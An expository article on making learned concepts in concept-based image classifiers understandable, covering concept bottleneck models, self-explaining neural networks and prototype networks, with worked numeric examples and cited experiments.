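# Making learned concepts understandable: similarity to examples, disentanglement and boundedness

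## Concept-based models and the three criteria

A concept-based model is a machine-learning model that first scores each of a set of concepts, such as "striped chest" or "narrow joint space", and then combines the scores into a prediction. Most such models are neural networks that classify images. Researchers build them as an alternative to "black-box" networks, which go straight from pixels to an answer without intermediate steps that a person can check. With a concept-based model, a radiologist or a birder can see which scores drove the answer and notice when one is wrong.

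All of this depends on the concepts meaning something to the person who looks at them. Designers commonly use three criteria to make concepts understandable. A concept should resemble concrete examples. It should be disentangled from the other concepts, so that its score tracks only one property of the input. Its score should also be bounded, staying within a fixed range such as 0 to 1. A computer can measure or enforce each of these criteria, but researchers have seldom tested with people whether experts understand the resulting concepts.

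### From a photograph to a class score

Take a photograph of a small brown bird that is either a Savannah sparrow or a Le Conte's sparrow, and a model with three concepts. One part of the model, the concept encoder, turns the photograph into three numbers, the concept activations. Another part, the predictor, holds a weight for every pairing of a concept with a species. It multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the products. With invented numbers:

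| Concept | Activation | Weight for Savannah | Contribution | Weight for Le Conte's | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| striped chest | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| warm-coloured eyebrow | 0.2 | −1.5 | −0.3 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| white throat | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| class score | | | 1.8 | | −0.3 |

The softmax function converts the two scores into probabilities, giving 89% for the Savannah sparrow. The table already shows that the model predicted this species mainly because it detected a striped chest and gives that concept a large weight.

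Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models*, write the rule for k concepts as s = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ, with one score per class. They define the explanation of a decision as the list of weight–activation pairs (wᵢ, cᵢ). The photograph influences the score only through these pairs, so the explanation is faithful, meaning that it includes everything the predictor used. The weights may be the same for every input or, as in the self-explaining neural network, vary with the input.

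That guarantee covers only the predictor. How the encoder got from the pixels to 0.9 remains hidden, and Bontempelli and colleagues call the concepts themselves "completely black-box". The label "striped chest" in the table was also added to help the reader, because a model that learns its own concepts provides only a placeholder such as "concept 1".

### Why accuracy is not enough

Training adjusts a network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly it is doing. If the loss counts only wrong species, any activation that helps tell the species apart can reduce it, whether that activation represents a striped chest or a mixture of stripe, twig and sky that happens to occur with Savannah sparrows. Bontempelli and colleagues give a toy example in which every positive image contains a green circle or a pink triangle and, by coincidence, a yellow square as well. A network could learn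 the circle and the triangle, but the square alone is enough to classify every training image correctly.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary network to name bird species from photographs. They then fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts human-named attributes from the network's internal activations. The probe got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3.1% to 3.4% for networks trained on attribute labels. On knee x-rays, the average correlation between recovered and true concepts was 0.72 for the probe and 0.84 for networks trained on concept labels. The ordinary networks' activations therefore contained much of the information about these concepts, but extracting it required a probe trained on human labels.

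The usual remedy is a regulariser, a term that designers add to the loss to favour some property other than accuracy:

total loss = classification loss + λ × penalty

The penalty might grow, for example, whenever the activations for "striped chest" and "white throat" rise and fall together across the training photographs. Training then reduces this correlation, and the number λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up to reduce it. A designer can also build a constraint into the architecture. If the encoder's last operation maps every number into the range from 0 to 1, all activations stay in that range, whatever the loss function. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, give the general reason for both kinds of constraint: without explicit constraints, a network's intermediate values may encode spurious correlations, and interpretations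 of them become unstable.

### What the criteria are for

The three criteria come from a single sentence by Bontempelli and colleagues. They write that regularisation terms encourage concepts that sufficiently expert people can understand, and that common criteria include similarity to concrete examples, disentanglement and boundedness. For similarity, they cite the self-explaining neural network of 2018, which presents a concept through the training inputs that activate it most, and a prototype network of 2019, which compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. They cite the 2018 work again for disentanglement. For boundedness, they cite Koh and colleagues, whose paper is mainly about something else, and they do not define the word. It most naturally means a range from 0 to 1. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works,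 describes this range as typical of continuous activations.

The same paper by Bontempelli and colleagues contains a fuller account of what good concepts would be. For a given decision, the concepts should together suffice to determine the correct label, and they should be approximately independent of one another. Each should also be semantically meaningful and easy to interpret, for instance because it is simple. (The weights have conditions of their own: they should rank the concepts by relevance and give next to nothing to irrelevant ones.)

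The criteria can be matched to these conditions, although Bontempelli and colleagues do not do so. Disentanglement is meant to promote independence. Similarity to examples is meant to give concepts meaning, since a person who sees five striped chests can guess what the concept is, and it may also make the concept easier to interpret. Boundedness can help only with ease of interpretation, because a reader can tell that 0.9 is high on a scale that ends at 1 but cannot judge 7.3 on a scale with no upper limit. None of the criteria does much for sufficiency, which the classification loss already rewards.

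An activation can be bounded between 0 and 1 and vary independently of all the others, yet not correspond to anything a person has a word for. Examples can also mislead. Bontempelli and colleagues observe that if a concept's best example is a yellow square, the concept may be responding to the shape, the colour or both, and the example alone is not enough to tell which.

### Concept bottleneck models

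Koh and colleagues made concepts understandable more directly, by using ones that people had already named. To build their concept bottleneck model, they take an ordinary network, resize one layer to have one neuron per concept, and add a loss that trains each neuron to match the human label for its concept. The layer is called a bottleneck because the predictor receives information about the input only through it. The labels are needed only during training, because the model predicts the concepts itself when given a new photograph.

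Koh and colleagues tested the design on two datasets that recur throughout this literature. Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB, holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers, not birders, marked 312 attributes on the photographs, and they were inconsistent: some called a belly red where others called it rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore used the majority label for each species. If more than half of the crows in the data were marked as having black wings, they labeled every crow as having black wings. They then kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species. This reduces the noise, but the labels now describe the species and may be false of the photograph. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bird photographed from behind can still carry the label "striped breast".

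The other dataset, from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), has 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, each of one knee at one visit. The task is to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a radiologist's rating of how severe the arthritis is, which Koh and colleagues reduced to four levels from 0 to 3. They used ten clinical findings as concepts, including bone spurs and joint-space narrowing, after dropping eight that were almost always absent. Each x-ray has its own concept labels, but some of the "absent" labels are assumptions. For patients who never reached the threshold for arthritis in either knee, radiologists assessed only joint-space narrowing, and the researchers filled in zeros for the other concepts.

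There are three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the encoder learns concepts from inputs while the predictor separately learns classes from the true concept labels. In sequential training, the encoder learns first and the predictor then learns from the encoder's predictions, mistakes included. In joint training both learn at once, and the loss is the class loss plus λ times the concept loss. The errors that Koh and colleagues report are close together on the x-rays and further apart on the birds (for the x-rays, the figure is the root mean square error on the 0–3 scale):

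| Training | What the predictor learns from | Wrong species, CUB | Grade error, OAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| independent | true concept labels | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| sequential | predictions of a finished encoder | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| joint | predictions of an encoder that is still learning | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| ordinary network | no concept labels at all | 17.5% | 0.441 |

Joint training recovers most of the lost accuracy on birds because the encoder can adjust the concepts to suit the task. With λ near zero, the joint model becomes an ordinary network, and with a very large λ it approaches the sequential model. Knab and colleagues note that joint training can produce leakage, which is extra information in the activations beyond what the concepts mean.

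### Interventions

Human-named concepts also let a person correct the model. Suppose that the encoder in the sparrow example had missed the stripes and given "striped chest" an activation of 0.1. The class scores would be 0.2 for Savannah and 0.5 for Le Conte's, so the model would predict Le Conte's. If a user who can see the stripes sets the activation to 1, the scores become 2.0 and −0.4, and the probability of Savannah rises from 43% to 92%. This correction is called an intervention. The user replaces a predicted concept value with the correct one, and the model recomputes its prediction without retraining.

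Koh and colleagues found that such corrections help a good deal. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and needed several such groups before the gain became large. The bird procedure was also more awkward because the sequential and joint predictors there take in logits, unbounded scores that the sigmoid function turns into probabilities, and no logit is the obvious value for "present". The researchers used the 95th percentile of the logits seen in training for a present concept and the 5th for an absent one.

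The training method also affects how much correcting the concepts helps. With all ten x-ray concepts corrected, the independent model did best, since its predictor had learned from true labels. A joint model with a very small λ got slightly worse when given the correct values, because its activations had drifted from what the labels meant and its predictor could no longer use the true values.

The experimenters made these corrections by copying the right values from the dataset, not by asking people to supply them. This procedure assumes a user who never misreads a concept, and Koh and colleagues say that showing a benefit for a radiologist would take more careful human studies.

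### Three kinds of evidence

The gap between simulated and real users appears throughout the field, so it helps to distinguish the kinds of evidence researchers use to show that a concept is understandable.

Automatic scores involve no people. A program measures, for example, how strongly the concepts correlate, or how similar the image regions that activate one of them are. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this functionally-grounded evaluation, and say that a good score on a regulariser counts only if experiments with people have already shown the regulariser to be appropriate. Automatic scores can differ from people's judgements. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, tested a published score for how many different meanings a single concept mixes together. The score relies on an AI model's descriptions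 of the image regions that activate the concept. Its results conflicted with earlier user studies of the same concept-based models, which had suggested that most concepts carried a single meaning.

Agreement with concept labels is tied more closely to human judgement, because people chose the concepts and labelled the examples. But a model can agree with the labels for the wrong reasons. Alshami and colleagues tested six concept bottleneck models on CUB, and five of them predicted 95% or 96% of the labels correctly. Yet when the researchers traced the pixels behind each activation, one common method placed only 26% to 40% of the evidence inside the correct part of the bird. Another method gave 53% to 68%, so the exact figures are not very reliable. In a further test on synthetic birds with one attribute swapped for another, the models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases.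 They had probably learned to recognise the species and reproduce its list of attributes, which species-level labels make easy.

Tests with people are the direct evidence of whether explanations are understandable, but they are rare. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and could confirm a human evaluation in only 128 (0.7%). They did not count comparisons with human labels as human evaluations. They searched for certain phrases in titles and abstracts, so they will have missed some studies, but even if ten times as many papers had a human evaluation, the share would be only 7%.

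Some of these tests use simple tasks that isolate the concept. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 participants looked for the intruder among five images, picked a further image that belonged to a concept, and either named the concept in a word or two or wrote "no pattern". A person who can do all three tasks understands something about the concept. Other tests measure whether concepts help people make an actual decision, which is a harder standard and depends on much besides understanding.

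In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues had 12 people with expertise in dermatology diagnose skin lesions and 104 lay people play Blackjack, with both groups using concept bottleneck models. Participants' decisions moved closer to the model's but did not become significantly more accurate. The closer agreement may not be a benefit, since some participants trusted the model when they should not have.

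Bogani and colleagues ran larger studies, with 705 participants in all. In one, people distinguished Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows. They were right 73% of the time unaided, 79% with the model's answer, 82% when they also saw its concepts and 83% when they could change them. The differences among the three kinds of help were not significant. About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. Excluding them raises the last figure to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the model's answer alone, but this may be because people who chose to make changes were more engaged. In the companion study, on fraudulent emails, concepts such as "time pressure" were more subjective, and changing them did not improve accuracy. Neither team compared concepts that meet one of the three criteria with concepts that fail it. The sparrow study also tested concepts under easy conditions,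 with only six concepts and photographs chosen to show all of them clearly.

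## How the self-explaining neural network builds in understandable concepts

*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) introduced the self-explaining neural network, which Bontempelli and colleagues cite for both similarity to examples and disentanglement. The network learns its concepts without human labels, so any meaning they have must come from the training loss or from how the designers present them afterwards.

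### From fixed weights to relevances

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola start from linear regression, a sum of input features with fixed weights. They give three reasons why people can read such a model. Its features are things that someone has measured, each weight shows how strongly and in which direction a feature pushes the result, and addition keeps the effects of the features apart. They then make the model more flexible while trying to keep these advantages. A neural network computes new weights for every input, and learned concepts replace the raw features, because a single pixel means little to a person. The result is

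f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

where hᵢ(x) is the activation of concept i for the input x, and θᵢ(x) is its relevance, the weight that the concept gets for this input. With several classes, each concept has one relevance per class. In the sparrow example, the weight of "striped chest" for the Savannah sparrow was 2.0 for every photograph. In a self-explaining network it might be 2.0 for a bird seen from the front and 0.3 for one seen from behind.

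This flexibility creates a loophole. Suppose that a model has a single concept whose activation is always 1. The formula then shrinks to f(x) = θ₁(x), and the relevance network does all the classifying by itself, as a black box with an empty explanation attached. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that without further constraints their model would be no more interpretable than any other deep network. They therefore require the relevances to be stable. For inputs x close to a given input x₀, the relevances may change only in proportion to the concepts:

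‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

The constant L may differ from one region of the input space to another. The formal definition of a self-explaining model also requires the concepts to be few and each to be "an interpretable representation of x". It doesn't specify how to make the concepts interpretable, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola leave that choice to the designer of each application.

A neural network still computes the relevances, even when they are stable. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, the conference that accepted the paper, objected in a report published online that this "just moves the uninterpretability". The architecture partly supports this objection. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, the concept encoder has two convolutional layers, while the relevance network has five much larger ones. A user who understood every concept would still not know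 why a concept's relevance is 2.0 for one image and 0.3 for the next.

### Three requirements and one loss

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask three things of learned concepts. Fidelity means that the concepts preserve the relevant information about the input. Diversity means that a few non-overlapping concepts are enough to represent any input. Grounding means that a person can understand each concept immediately. The loss that they print is

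classification loss + λ × stability penalty + ξ × reconstruction loss

and the requirements enter it to very different degrees:

| Aim | Means | Place in training |
|---|---|---|
| stable relevances | stability penalty | a term in the loss |
| fidelity | rebuilding the input from the concepts | a term in the loss |
| diversity | sparsity, so that few concepts are active at once | described in the text, but without its own term in the printed loss |
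| grounding | showing the training examples that activate each concept most | none; it happens after training |

The stability penalty compares two quantities. One is how the class score changes when the pixels change slightly. The other is how the score would change if the relevances stayed fixed and only the concepts responded. By the product rule of calculus, the difference between the two is

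h₁∇θ₁ + h₂∇θ₂ + … + hₖ∇θₖ

where ∇θᵢ is the rate at which relevance i changes with the pixels. The penalty is the size of this sum. It therefore closes the loophole above: if the only concept is always 1, every change in the score comes from the relevance, and the penalty counts all of it. But it contains no measure of what the concepts mean, and it does not require them to be stable. A concept that mixes stripe, twig and sky incurs no penalty as long as its relevance changes slowly.

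The reconstruction loss does act on the concepts. The encoder compresses an image into a few activations, and a second network, the decoder, tries to redraw the image from them. Together they form an autoencoder. The loss grows with the difference between the two images, so it favours whatever helps to redraw the original, including the slant and thickness of a handwritten digit, which matter little for telling a 4 from a 9. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, which describes an attempt to improve the design, argues, for this and other reasons, that an autoencoder by itself does not guarantee any of the three requirements. The NIPS reviewer made a similar point. To reward the network specifically for rebuilding meaningful features, a designer would already need to know which features are meaningful, and without that knowledge nothing guarantees that the concepts are easier to interpret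 than the pixels.

To ground the concepts, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola show a grid of the training examples that activate each one most strongly. They also suggest generating an artificial image that activates one concept and no others, or displaying the encoder's internal filters, but they leave both for later work. The grid is made after training, so it doesn't affect which concepts the network learns. The network is therefore a weak precedent for the idea that a regulariser can make concepts resemble examples.

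Sinha, Xiong and Zhang later added a loss term they call concept grounding (*A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning*, 2024). It pulls the activations for each image towards an average for its class. For clocks, for example, the average might cover both photographs and drawings. This makes activations more consistent between the two kinds of picture, but it does not use human judgement either.

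### Sparsity is weaker than disentanglement

It is not entirely clear from the printed loss how Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola enforced sparsity. Their appendix calls ξ the "sparsity strength parameter", but in the formula ξ multiplies the reconstruction loss. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks: A Review*, Elbaghdadi's account of how four graduate students rebuilt the network from scratch, treats the last term as the sum of a reconstruction loss and a sparsity loss. Sinha and colleagues, in their version, write the sparsity loss as the sum of the absolute values of the activations.

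Whatever the exact term, sparsity limits how many concepts are active for one input. Disentanglement limits what each concept responds to. The two can pull in opposite directions, as an invented example with four kinds of handwritten stroke shows. Both models in the table have four concepts, and each active concept has an activation of 1:

| Stroke | Active concepts, model A | Active concepts, model B |
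|---|---|---|
| thick and round | "thick", "round" | "thick and round" |
| thick and straight | "thick", "straight" | "thick and straight" |
| thin and round | "thin", "round" | "thin and round" |
| thin and straight | "thin", "straight" | "thin and straight" |

Each concept in model A tracks either thickness or shape, while each concept in model B mixes the two. A sparsity penalty would still favour model B, because it has one active concept per stroke and model A has two. Elbaghdadi makes the same criticism, that a sparse autoencoder can represent an image with few concepts while a single concept stands for both thickness and roundness.

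A sparsity penalty also does not stop a network from using the same few concepts for every image. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2020) addresses this separately. One part of its loss rewards a network for concentrating its activation on few concepts for each image, and another rewards it for spreading activation over many concepts across a batch. The second part makes the network use all its concepts, but it does not separate the underlying properties. Model B would do well on both parts, since every stroke activates one concept and all four concepts are used.

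### What the first experiments tested

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first checked that the constraints do not greatly reduce accuracy. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the network classified 99.11% of test images correctly without the stability penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty they tried. On CIFAR-10 it reached 78.56%, which they describe as on par with other models of that size. The students who rebuilt the network obtained similar accuracy on MNIST, 98.9% according to the code page for *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, but Elbaghdadi reports that strengthening the penalty reduced accuracy considerably more than the original paper had indicated.

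The remaining measurements mostly concern the relevances. To test whether a relevance reflects a concept's real influence, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set the relevance to zero and measured how far the probability of the predicted class dropped. To test stability, they searched for similar inputs with very different relevances, and found fewer such cases than with popular methods that explain a network after training. In the tests on tabular data, such as criminal-risk records, the concepts were the columns of the table, so those results are not evidence about learned concepts.

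Keeping the relevances stable also does not keep the concepts stable. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, made small, deliberately chosen changes to images of digits. They could alter an image of a 9 so that its concept activations were close to those of a 2, while the network still classified it as a 9 and the relevances hardly changed. A person reading the explanation would see the concepts of a 2 beside the label "9". The stability condition permits this because it limits changes in the relevances but not in the concepts.

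The 2018 paper's evidence that its concepts are understandable consists of pictures and the researchers' own interpretations of them. In the digit experiment, they write that concept 3 "seems to be associated with diagonal strokes", mostly from 7s, and that another concept largely represents stylised 2s. Elbaghdadi looked at the same figure and described concept 3 as a horizontal dash together with a diagonal stroke, adding that such explanations "require some imagination". On CIFAR-10, the concepts showed dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. One explanation did seem useful, as it suggested that the blue background had led the network to mistake a deer for a ship. But Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did not ask participants to name the concepts or predict which new images would activate them. Later studies of this kind used other models.

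### A comparison with radiologists' concepts

Koh and colleagues provided an outside check when they introduced the concept bottleneck model. They trained a self-explaining network with ten concepts to grade the knee x-rays, giving it the same kind of image network as their own models. They then fitted linear probes to its ten activations to see how well these could predict the ten clinical findings that radiologists had recorded. Koh and colleagues had rescaled the findings so that always guessing the average would give an error of about 1:

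| Network | Source of the concept predictions | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| concept bottleneck model | the layer trained on the radiologists' labels | 0.527 to 0.543 |
| self-explaining network | linear probes on its ten concept activations | 0.676 |
| ordinary network | linear probes on its most informative layer | 0.680 |

Very roughly, predictions with an error of 0.68 account for half of the variation in the findings, and predictions with an error of 0.53 account for about 70%. The difference between the self-explaining and the ordinary network is far smaller than the variation between training runs, so on this task the constraints on the self-explaining network gave no measurable advantage in recovering the concepts that experts use.

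The comparison is a little unfair to the self-explaining network, because its probes used only ten numbers, while the probes on the ordinary network used a much wider layer, the best of several the researchers tried. The ten learned concepts still did equally well, which could even count in their favour. The evidence is also thin. Koh and colleagues trained the self-explaining network only twice, and could not run it on the bird photographs because it needed too much memory. They used the publicly available code, in which Elbaghdadi later reported "a major bug". Elbaghdadi did not say what the bug was, so its effect on the result is unknown.

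More basically, a probe can combine all ten activations to predict one finding, so a low error would not have shown that any single concept matched a bone spur. Koh and colleagues call accurate probes necessary but not sufficient for interpreting a network in terms of known concepts. A high error does not prove that the concepts are incomprehensible either, because the network may have learned some visible feature of the knee that is not among the ten findings. To find out, somebody would have had to show the top examples to radiologists.

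### One concept at a time

In *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) later examined the learned concepts individually. They used artificial datasets, including computer-generated pictures, for which they knew the true concepts. They tested how well each learned concept alone could predict each true one, and compared the results with those that perfectly matched concepts would give. The self-explaining network's individual concepts corresponded poorly to the true ones because the information about each true concept was spread over many activations. Some methods designed for disentanglement scored better, even though they had no class labels to learn from.

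Results on handwritten digits are more favourable. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) compared five concepts from a self-explaining network with four human-defined ones: loops, vertical lines, horizontal lines and curvature. Three of the five correlated well with a loop, a vertical line or a horizontal line, and the other two matched none. The good matches were not exclusive. The concept that correlated at 0.71 with vertical lines also correlated at −0.69 with curvature, though this may partly reflect the digits themselves, since a 1 has a vertical line and no curve.

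The students who rebuilt the network were less impressed by the explanations as a whole. Elbaghdadi writes that they struggled to find a digit whose explanation made sense, and that the ones that did were not representative. This too is the judgement of a few researchers looking at pictures, but it is relevant to how much to trust the few examples in the original paper. The students also objected to describing a concept only by the images that activate it most, because the images that activate it least, or a series from low to high activation, could suggest a different meaning.

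Digits are also an easy case. Sinha and colleagues measured how much the concepts for two images of the same class overlap, from 0 (none shared) to 1 (identical sets). Self-explaining networks averaged between 0.61 and 0.81 on digits, but only 0.21 to 0.31 on photographs and drawings of everyday objects. Two alarm clocks may look different enough to warrant partly different concepts, and the test was harder because the networks had to apply what they had learned from one style of picture to another. Still, someone who had learned what a concept meant from one picture of a clock would often not find it active in the next.

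Researchers still use the architecture, sometimes more for its relevance scores than for its concepts. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) attributes the network's explainability to the relevance scores and their stability, and *CoxSE* (2026) adapts the design to predict survival times. *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the link between concepts and classes, so that each concept can only count for a class, count against it or have no effect.

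## How models tie concepts to training examples

Designers describe two different uses of training examples as making concepts similar to concrete examples. The self-explaining neural network picks out training examples only after it has learned its concepts. Prototype networks use examples earlier. They store points that represent training images, or parts of them, and compute each concept activation from how close the input is to one of these points.

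### Illustrating a concept and defining it

The examples in a self-explaining network only illustrate its concepts, which exist without them. In a prototype network, the concept activation h(x) has a prescribed form:

h(x) = g(d²), where d² = ‖z(x) − p‖²

Here z(x) is the network's internal representation of the input x, a list of numbers. The prototype p is a stored list of the same length, d is the distance between z(x) and p, and g is a function that decreases as d grows. If p is the internal representation of an actual training example, the concept means "close to this example".

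The difference shows when someone changes the examples. Replacing the pictures displayed for a concept in a self-explaining network changes no prediction. Replacing a prototype changes the concept's activation for nearly every input, and so may change predictions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, use this point to argue for prototypes. Pictures found after training "do not participate in the actual model computation", so explanations that rely on them may not be faithful. (Theirs is the prototype network that Bontempelli and colleagues cite, under its publication date of 2019.)

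Prototype networks are concept-based models because their similarity scores serve as concept activations, though Ji and colleagues list them as a separate category.

### Whole images as prototypes

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, combined prototypes with an autoencoder. For handwritten digits, their encoder compresses the 784 pixels of an image into 40 numbers, and the model stores 15 prototypes of the same size. To classify a new digit, the model computes the squared distance from its encoding to every prototype, multiplies the distances by learned weights, and adds up the products to get a score for each class. The decoder can turn any 40 numbers into a picture, so the researchers can look at the prototypes.

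Because this predictor works with distances, the important weights are negative. The prototype that looks like a 0 has a weight of −25.66 for class 0, so an image far from it gets a very low score for that class.

Nothing so far makes a prototype resemble a training image. Li and colleagues add two regularisers for this:

total loss = classification loss + λ × reconstruction loss + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂

R₁ is the squared distance from each prototype to the nearest encoded training image, averaged over the prototypes. This term pulls every prototype towards some training image. R₂ is the squared distance from each encoded training image to its nearest prototype, averaged over the images, and it pulls every image towards some prototype.

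The model needs both R₁ and R₂, as an invented example shows. Suppose the encoder places three training images at 0, 1 and 10 on a line. With prototypes at 0 and 1, R₁ is a perfect 0, but R₂ is 27 because the image at 10 is far from both prototypes. With prototypes at 0, 1, 5 and 10, R₂ is a perfect 0, but R₁ is 4 because the prototype at 5 resembles no training image.

Li and colleagues saw both failures when they trained a network to identify which of 11 angles a car was pictured from. Without R₁, the decoded prototypes did not look like real images. Without R₂, some prototypes resembled one another and the set did not represent the full range of images. With both terms, the network was 93.5% accurate, compared with 94.2% for a similar network without the interpretable parts. On digits the difference was negligible, with 99.22% correct compared with 99.23%.

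Prototypes are only loosely tied to real examples. R₁ pulls a prototype towards a training image but does not make the two identical, and to save computation Li and colleagues search for the nearest image only within a small random batch. The pictures of the prototypes are also the decoder's reconstructions. All 11 car prototypes came out in the same average colour, since a car's colour is unrelated to its angle. A prototype's appearance can also be misleading about which class it is most strongly weighted for. One that looked like a 2 had a stronger weight for the class 7 (−4.82) than for the class 2 (−2.69). Li and colleagues point out that it would look like a 7 with its tail hidden.

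### How ProtoPNet compares parts of images

Chen and colleagues modified this design to create the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet. Its prototypes represent parts of images, which allows finer comparisons. Each prototype also ends up identical to the internal representation of a real training patch, so the network does not need a decoder, which had failed to draw realistic prototypes for natural photographs.

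An ordinary image network first turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 cells, or patches, holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describes roughly one region of the photograph. A prototype is a list of the same length. Every class gets ten prototypes, which makes 2,000 for the 200 bird species in CUB. The network measures the squared distance d² between each prototype and each patch, and converts it into a similarity:

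similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The logarithm is natural, and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.0001, a squared distance of 0 gives a similarity of about 9.2, a squared distance of 0.1 gives 2.4, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7. The similarity approaches 0 as the distance grows. The function is very steep near a perfect match, so reducing the squared distance from 1 to 0.1 adds only 1.7 to the similarity, while reducing it from 0.1 to 0 adds another 6.8.

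For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest similarity among the 49 patches. This number is the concept activation, and it measures how strongly the part appears somewhere in the image. The final layer then takes a weighted sum of the activations, as in the earlier sparrow example. Take that photograph again, and suppose that the model has just three prototypes and simple weights of 1 and 0:

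| Prototype | d² to the nearest patch | Similarity | Weight for Savannah | Contribution | Weight for Le Conte's | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chest of a Savannah sparrow | 0.1 | 2.4 | 1 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| wing of a Savannah sparrow | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| head of a Le Conte's sparrow | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| class score | | | | 3.1 | | 0.7 |

The softmax function turns these scores into a probability of 92% for the Savannah sparrow. The explanation is that the chest in the photograph looks like the chest in the prototype's training image, and a user can see the two side by side. If the photograph were that training image, d² would be 0 for the chest prototype. Its similarity would rise to 9.2 and, with the other distances unchanged, the class score would rise to 9.9.

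In a real example from Chen and colleagues, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 against a prototype head of the same species, and its wing scores 4.392 against a prototype wing. If ε is 0.0001, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.0014 and 0.012.

### How ProtoPNet learns its prototypes

Training has three stages. In the first, the image network and the prototypes learn together while the final weights stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. (With these weights, the sparrow scores above would be 2.7 and −0.9.) The loss is

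classification loss + λ₁ × cluster cost + λ₂ × separation cost

The cluster cost is the smallest squared distance between any patch of a training image and any prototype of its own species, averaged over all training images. Reducing it brings at least one patch of each Savannah sparrow image close to a Savannah prototype. The separation cost is the negative of the same average, computed with the prototypes of all other species, so reducing it moves the patches of a Savannah sparrow image away from the prototypes of Le Conte's sparrow.

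The cluster cost is a version of R₂ for parts and species. The separation cost is new, and it affects what kind of concept the network can learn. Chen and colleagues want the prototypes of a species to show features that are characteristic of that species and absent from others. By this standard, a striped chest shared by a dozen sparrow species is a poor prototype, even though it would be useful in a field guide. Neither cost keeps the ten prototypes of a single species different from one another. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues start from this weakness, writing that prototypes usually focus on repetitive and redundant concepts.

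The second stage, projection, does the work of R₁ by force. It replaces each prototype with the nearest patch representation from all training images of its species:

p ← the patch z, among all patches from that species, for which ‖z − p‖ is smallest

From then on, the prototype is a training patch as far as the network is concerned. The move could spoil predictions, so Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about its effect. If the prototypes move only a little compared with their distances from the image's patches, then the score of the correct class falls by at most

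Δ = m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

and the score of any other class rises by at most the same amount. Here m is the number of prototypes per class, and δ, between 0 and 1, expresses how far the prototypes may move. A correct prediction is safe if its score leads the next one by at least 2Δ. For ten prototypes per class, 2Δ is never below about 13.9, a lead that corresponds to odds of a million to one. The theorem therefore protects only very confident predictions, though projection may do little harm to the others in practice.

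The third stage adjusts only the final weights. Keeping the network and the prototypes fixed makes the problem convex, so any solution the computer settles on is the best one. Chen and colleagues penalise the absolute size of the weights between prototypes and other species, which pushes these weights from −0.5 towards 0. They do this to avoid reasoning of the form "it is this species because it is not that one".

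A prototype is a list of numbers, so showing it as an image requires choosing which pixels to display. Chen and colleagues enlarge the 7 × 7 map of similarities to the size of the training photograph and draw the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values. The rectangle is an estimate of where the patch lies, even though the stored numbers are exact.

On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNets built on six image networks were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the corresponding ordinary networks, and two were more accurate. Chen and colleagues noticed that some prototypes matched the background, and they removed prototypes whose nearest training patches came from a mixture of species.

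### Smaller explanations

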